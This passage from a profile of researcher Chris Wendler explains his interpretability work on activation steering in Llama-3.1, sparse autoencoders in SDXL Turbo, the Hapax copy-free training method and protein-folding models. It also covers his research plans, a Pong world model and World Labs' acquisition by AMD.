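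The team then searched layer 16 for a single direction that carries the choice. With u as a direction of length 1 and h as the list of activations, the intervention is:

new h = h − (u·h)u + c·u

The middle term removes h's component along u, and the last term replaces it with a chosen value c. The team used c = 6 to make the model follow the text and c = −6 to make it rely on its own knowledge. They learned u from pairs of prompts that differed only in the instruction, adjusting it until swapping this component also swapped the answer.

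With only c in place of the instruction, the trained model scored 83%, compared with 95% with the instruction. The same direction also worked in versions of Llama-3.1 without this training. The ordinary instruction-following model scored 73%, well above its score with written instructions. The base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions, did better than the steered trained model when given ten worked examples, but scored 0% without them. The direction had little effect on a base model that the team had trained on the task, possibly because its parameters had moved furthest from those of the model in which they found u.

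The transfer suggests that the extra training used an existing mechanism. Wendler writes that this idea came from Minder's master's thesis, which found that models largely reuse their internal mechanisms during such training. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-v0.3 7B. The method's main limitation is that it works less well when the text changes only one step of a calculation than when the model can copy its answer straight from the text.

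Minder designed and ran the interpretability experiments, and Kevin Du coordinated the project and trained the models. Wendler started the project and proposed the task with Du and Niklas Stoehr. He also advised on the method and shared training code.

Wendler's grammar work with Saibo Geng, called constrained decoding, controls a model from outside, by allowing only next tokens that fit the grammar.

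### Sparse autoencoders in an image model

Wendler and Viacheslav Surkov, as joint first authors, extended SAEs from language models to image models. They studied SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can turn random noise into a picture in one to four steps. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (2025) cites the first version of their paper, *Unpacking SDXL Turbo*. The latest version, *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024), adds Antonio Mari and David Bau as authors.

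The text prompt enters SDXL Turbo through 11 blocks of layers. The team switched off each block in turn, looked at the resulting pictures, and kept the four blocks that seemed to matter most. They then generated images from 1.5 million captions, one step each, and recorded what each of the four blocks added at every point of a 16 × 16 grid. This gave 384 million activation vectors per block. They trained a separate SAE on each block's vectors, typically with 5,120 features.

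Adding or removing features by hand suggested that one block sets the composition, another adds local details, and a third handles colour, texture and style. The fourth, in the middle of the network, had subtle effects that were hard to describe. Users of the model already knew about the composition and style blocks, so the new part was the finer detail and the attempt to measure the roles:

| Block | Texture score | Colour variation | Pixel change inside / outside active area |
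|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 0.16 | 86.2 | 128.9 / 105.6 |
| Unclear | 0.14 | 84.7 | 59.9 / 29.8 |
| Detail | 0.18 | 86.3 | 88.6 / 37.1 |
| Style | 0.20 | 73.8 | 98.9 / 34.7 |

To calculate the texture score, the team activated one feature with an empty prompt and used another model, CLIP, to measure how well the picture matched the word "texture". Photographs of real textures scored 0.18. Colour variation measures how much the colours differ within the area where a feature is active. The last column shows how much the picture changed when the team strengthened a feature. It follows the paper's text in treating the larger number as the change inside the active area, although the caption of the paper's table reverses the labels.

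All three measures support the style role. The detail role is less certain, because features in both the detail block and the unclear block act locally. The composition block's features have the most widespread effects, as expected.

Surkov and colleagues also built an editing test from pairs of prompts, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny instead. They generated both pictures from the same noise, then moved the features that differed most from one into the other. SAE features did better than single neurons or whole activations in eight of nine kinds of edit. The exception was deleting objects, because the object often reappeared somewhere else. Edits to colour, material, background and style relied mostly on the style block, and the rest mostly on the detail block.

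The procedure rarely picked features from the composition block, which surprised the team because the block's effects had looked strong when examined by hand. The paired pictures may have had similar compositions to begin with. Either way, the test does little to confirm the block's role in composition, and the evidence for that role still comes mostly from inspection.

The SAEs also worked without retraining in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the slower SDXL model, and the team reports early results on the newer FLUX. With ten features active at each point, the SAEs captured only 59% to 74% of the variation in the four blocks' activations, and the other seven blocks have no SAEs.

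## Training experiments, research plans and the move from Northeastern to World Labs

Wendler's EPFL papers gave evidence that language models share concepts and grammar across languages, but not how the models came to do so, because their training was already over. The research plan he wrote in January 2025 for Bau's lab at Northeastern is mostly about how such abilities form. Under the subtitle "How does stochastic gradient descent implement algorithms?", Wendler poses five questions:

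- How do language models become able to learn a task from examples in the prompt? Their initial training only teaches them to predict the next token, and Wendler finds it puzzling that in-context learning comes out of that.
- How do representations shared by several languages form?
- Why does instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out a range of written instructions, also improve it on tasks outside that range?
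- What changes inside a language model when developers train it to reason at length before answering, as DeepSeek did with R1?
- Can researchers extract scientific insights from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model?

For the first four, he wanted to pair small models with large ones. In a small model trained on a board game, the researcher knows which intermediate results would be useful: the state of the board, whose turn it is, which moves are legal and who is winning. Wendler proposed to train a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) for each of these and track its accuracy as the model trained. If a probe starts to succeed, that suggests the model has begun to compute that result, though the model may not use it.

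For the large models, he planned to study saved copies of OLMo, a family of language models with public training code and data. He also wanted to run instruction tuning himself, varying the number, type and timing of the tasks, which could show how the training data affect the models.

Bau's lab had the tools for work at this scale. Researchers use the nnsight software library to write code that reads or changes a model's activations, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs that code on its own machines. They can therefore study models as large as Llama-3.1-405B, whose 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each.

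Studying reasoning models required new methods as well as computing power. Most interpretability research examines how a model predicts a single token, while R1 writes long chains of reasoning. Wendler mentions a project with colleagues at EPFL and ETH on stories whose characters hold different beliefs. The project had stalled because no method could track those beliefs through a long text.

Wendler's later page for students still lists R1, shared languages and instruction following, but it drops in-context learning and replaces AlphaFold with ESMFold. Image models, which the earlier plan kept as a fallback in case the protein work failed, are now a main direction, along with a proposed AI agent that would analyse their features automatically. The page also adds world models. He asks whether they form lasting representations of a scene without being trained to, whether they learn something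 like intuitive physics, and how to transfer a large model's general knowledge to one that responds to actions.

The papers only partly followed the plan's five questions. Bau lists joint work with Wendler on in-context learning, proteins and image models, but no joint paper on how R1 learned to reason or how shared languages form in training. Bau's list also includes two works outside those questions: *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), with Rager and Gandikota, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a research report with Wendler as the second of 38 authors.

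### Training a model without credit for copying

The in-context learning paper is the clearest case of Wendler changing how a model is trained. It starts from a 2022 observation by Olsson and others that language models suddenly become good at copying text from earlier in the context early in training, and that their in-context learning improves at the same time. Olsson and others suggested that the copying mechanism, called an induction circuit, underlies a wide range of in-context learning.

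The circuit uses attention heads, and each layer's attention component consists of several. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, with each word a single token. At "Potter", one head records that the previous token was "Harry". At the second "Harry", an induction head uses that record to attend to "Potter" and raises the score of "Potter" as the next token.

A language model can't solve every task by copying from its prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) calls such tasks abstractive and tests whether a model still learns them when training gives it no credit for copying. Wendler is the last of the seven authors, a position that often goes to a supervisor. The paper is due to appear at the EMNLP conference in 2026, and Şahin's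 master's thesis is titled *In-Context Learning Without Copying*.

They call their method Hapax, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Ordinary training computes an error, the loss, at every position. Hapax skips a position if the same pair of tokens has already occurred in the context:

loss = −average of log p(token t | all earlier tokens), over positions t where the pair (token t−1, token t) is new

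The model still processes the second "Potter" as part of the text, but it gains nothing by predicting it.

The team trained two models with a billion parameters each, one ordinary and one with Hapax, from the same random starting point on the same 41.7 billion tokens. Hapax skipped 13.2 billion of them, or 32%. That alone might have weakened the model, so a third model skipped equally many positions at random for the first 5,000 of the 19,900 training steps. After those 5,000 steps, the team tested all three on completing a repeated sequence of random tokens. The ordinary model scored 93.7%, the randomly masked one 93.5% and the Hapax model 13.3%. The loss of copying therefore came from which positions Hapax skipped, not how many.

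The abstractive test had 34 tasks, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples. The team therefore repeated the test using only examples whose answers differed from the correct one. The table shows average accuracy in per cent at the end of training.

| Tasks | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
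|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| World knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The last two columns probably make Hapax look better than it is. When the right answer is missing from the examples, any answer a model copies from them is wrong. This lowers the ordinary model's score because it tends to copy. Its score on judging whether a text is positive or negative fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. Hapax tends to avoid copying because its training rewards predictions only where the text does not repeat.

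The word-form and translation tasks are a fairer comparison, since their answers rarely recur and the scores hardly change between the two tests. Hapax did better on both kinds of task, although both models translated badly. Hapax put 78.2% of verbs correctly into the past tense, for example, against 55.3% for the ordinary model. One exception is capitalising a whole word, where Hapax scored 59.0% and the ordinary model 78.2%, perhaps because the answer is nearly a copy of the question.

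The two models also acquired abstractive abilities at similar points in training, but their attention heads developed differently. Şahin and colleagues measured how strongly each head attends to the token it would need to copy. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads suddenly rose above 80% on this measure. Only one did so in the Hapax model, and it took 1,800 steps. Six of the ten highest-scoring Hapax heads lowered the probability of the correct token, compared with two in the ordinary model. Both models developed function-vector heads, which Bau's lab had earlier identified as carrying information about which task to perform.

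The results also cast doubt on a common measure of in-context learning, which turned out to track mostly copying. The measure subtracts a model's loss at the 500th token from its loss at the 50th, and a large difference is taken to mean that the model uses context well. This difference rises suddenly in ordinary training and is smaller under Hapax. But on tokens that copying cannot predict, the ordinary model shows no sudden rise and does not differ significantly from the Hapax model.

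Şahin and colleagues conclude that abstractive learning is less closely tied to the sudden appearance of induction circuits than researchers had thought. Hapax weakened copying without removing it, so abstractive learning may still need a copying circuit. A stricter version also counted near-identical tokens as repeats and skipped 52.5% of positions during training. Copying fell further, but average abstractive accuracy also fell, to 10.9% in the standard test. This could mean that the circuit matters for abstractive learning, or that the model had too little left to learn from.

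The main comparison is also based on one training run per method. Two more pairs of runs, on different hardware and with different numerical precision, showed similar trends, as did a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters.

Changing how much the model benefited from copying worked better than trying to suppress the circuit directly, which the team had done first. When they penalised the circuit's attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset induction heads to random values during training, a smaller model formed about three times as many of them as usual.

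### Charge and distance in protein models

The protein paper, whose lead authors are Wendler and Lu, goes furthest towards answering the plan's fifth question. Transplanting activations had shown when the models determine a protein's shape, and Lu and colleagues then looked for the chemistry and geometry behind it.

They began with electric charge, because opposite charges on facing strands help to hold real hairpins together. They averaged the activations of positively charged amino acids, subtracted the average for negatively charged ones, and so obtained a "charge direction" v. In proteins with two neighbouring helices, they then changed the activations h:

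first helix: new h = h + αv

second helix: new h = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. When the team made this change in the early blocks, all three models folded some of these regions into hairpins. As a control, the team gave both strands of existing hairpins the same charge, and the strands moved about 10 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). This suggests that charge affects the models' folds much as it would in physics, and that the hairpins did not form merely because the activations were disturbed.

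In the late blocks, distance mattered more. A linear formula applied to the activations for a pair of amino acids accounted for about 90% of the variation in the distance between them. Shifting those activations towards values for 5.5 ångströms, the usual gap between facing strands, also produced hairpins.

The three models store this information in similar ways. The team used a linear map to convert pair activations from OpenFold and Boltz-1 into ESMFold's format, then transplanted them into ESMFold. At best, this produced hairpins in about 15% of cases with OpenFold's activations and 10% with Boltz-1's, compared with 22% with ESMFold's own.

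Biologists already knew that charge stabilises hairpins, so this is a check that the models contain known science. Wendler's plan made such a check its first milestone. The second was to discover concepts new to biologists, which the paper does not do. The artificial hairpins may not be possible proteins. The models gave them low confidence scores, and the team could not find amino acid sequences that would fold into them. Lu and colleagues studied only hairpins and helices, which are small and local, and larger structures may form differently.

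Other researchers have since examined ESMFold with sparse autoencoders. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) reports that 91% of the pair representation is geometric, which fits the finding about distance. Known biochemistry supports about 73% of the links the paper traces between features. The other 27% could include discoveries but could also be mistakes.

### What Wendler expects from interpretability

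Wendler argues for learning science from models. Nobody can write an efficient protein-folding program by hand, but training produced one, AlphaFold, and he argues that any insight it contains is locked in its parameters. As a precedent, he cites a study in which Schut and others extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. He proposed to search AlphaFold for similar concepts by looking for features that form late in training and that an earlier, weaker copy of the model can learn.

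Wendler partly acknowledges a weakness in the analogy. A grandmaster can try out a chess idea at the board, but people find both amino acid sequences and folded shapes hard to interpret. He is not a trained biologist, and he wrote that the project would need biologists and might not produce the insights he hoped for.

Wendler says much less about safety. He expects that a better understanding of mechanisms will let people adapt models with less data, for example to make them multicultural and safe, but he does not explain how. His plan, homepage and page for students contain no other statement on AI risk or governance.

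He also questions the field's usual unit of explanation, the circuit, which is a part of the network that accounts for its behaviour on some task. On the students' page, Wendler compares transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to programs for graphics processors. He argues that people are bad at writing such programs directly but good at designing transformers that learn them. He therefore asks whether another abstraction would describe them better than circuits do, and suggests starting from RASP, a small programming language modelled on the operations of a transformer. He leaves the question open, and elsewhere on the page he still asks whether models have an instruction-following circuit.

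Wendler describes himself as a hands-off adviser. Full-time students get a 45-minute meeting every week, and half-time students get one every two weeks. He also helps them find computing power and contacts. He expects students to soon know more than he does about the details of their projects, and to treat publication as a by-product of learning and building something interesting. He writes that anyone who wants close guidance should look for another adviser. Because demand is high, he replies only to applicants who send a work sample, which should take two to eight hours.

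### Pong, World Labs and AMD

Wendler's homepage has a small, playable world model that imitates Pong, the early video game in which players hit a ball back and forth. He describes it as a "frame-autoregressive transformer trained with rectified flow matching", where "frame-autoregressive" means that it generates each picture from the ones before it. A model of this kind has to infer the ball's position and speed from earlier pictures, whereas an ordinary Pong program stores them as numbers. It needs more than one picture because a single picture does not show which way the ball is moving.

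Rectified flow is a way of training a model to turn noise into pictures. In its standard form, training mixes a real picture with random noise:

mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × picture, with t between 0 and 1

The network learns to predict the difference, picture − noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and adds the predicted difference in small steps.

The homepage gives no figures for the model's size, training data or accuracy, and Wendler warns that the demonstration may be offline. The demonstration shows that he has built a working small-scale world model, but it does not resolve his questions about lasting representations or intuitive physics.

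World Labs uses a similar recipe for Atlas, a far larger model introduced on 1 September 2026. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes it as an autoregressive transformer that uses rectified flow and works with text, images, camera positions and depth maps. From a few pictures, it can generate up to a minute of video along a camera path the user specifies, or reconstruct a scene in 3D. Its average 3D reconstruction error was 2.5%, compared with 2.9% for the best of five specialised models.

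Human raters also preferred Atlas to five video models for following a camera path, with between 75% and 94% choosing Atlas, depending on the competing model. This comparison favours Atlas, because the competing models do not accept camera positions directly and were given the path as a written description. World Labs credits the announcement to its team and names no individuals, so it is unclear whether Wendler worked on Atlas, despite its resemblance to his Pong model.

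World Labs announced on 28 September that it was joining AMD. The price was about $8.2 billion, entirely in shares, according to Evertiq's *AMD to acquire World Labs in $8.2 billion all-stock deal* (2026). EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026) reports that AMD announced on 16 November that it had completed the purchase. World Labs' co-founder Fei-Fei Li became AMD's chief scientist, and AMD plans for World Labs' researchers to work with its engineers on hardware, software and systems. There is no evidence of Wendler's position after the sale, because the April copy of his homepage and Bau's mid-2026 CV both predate it.
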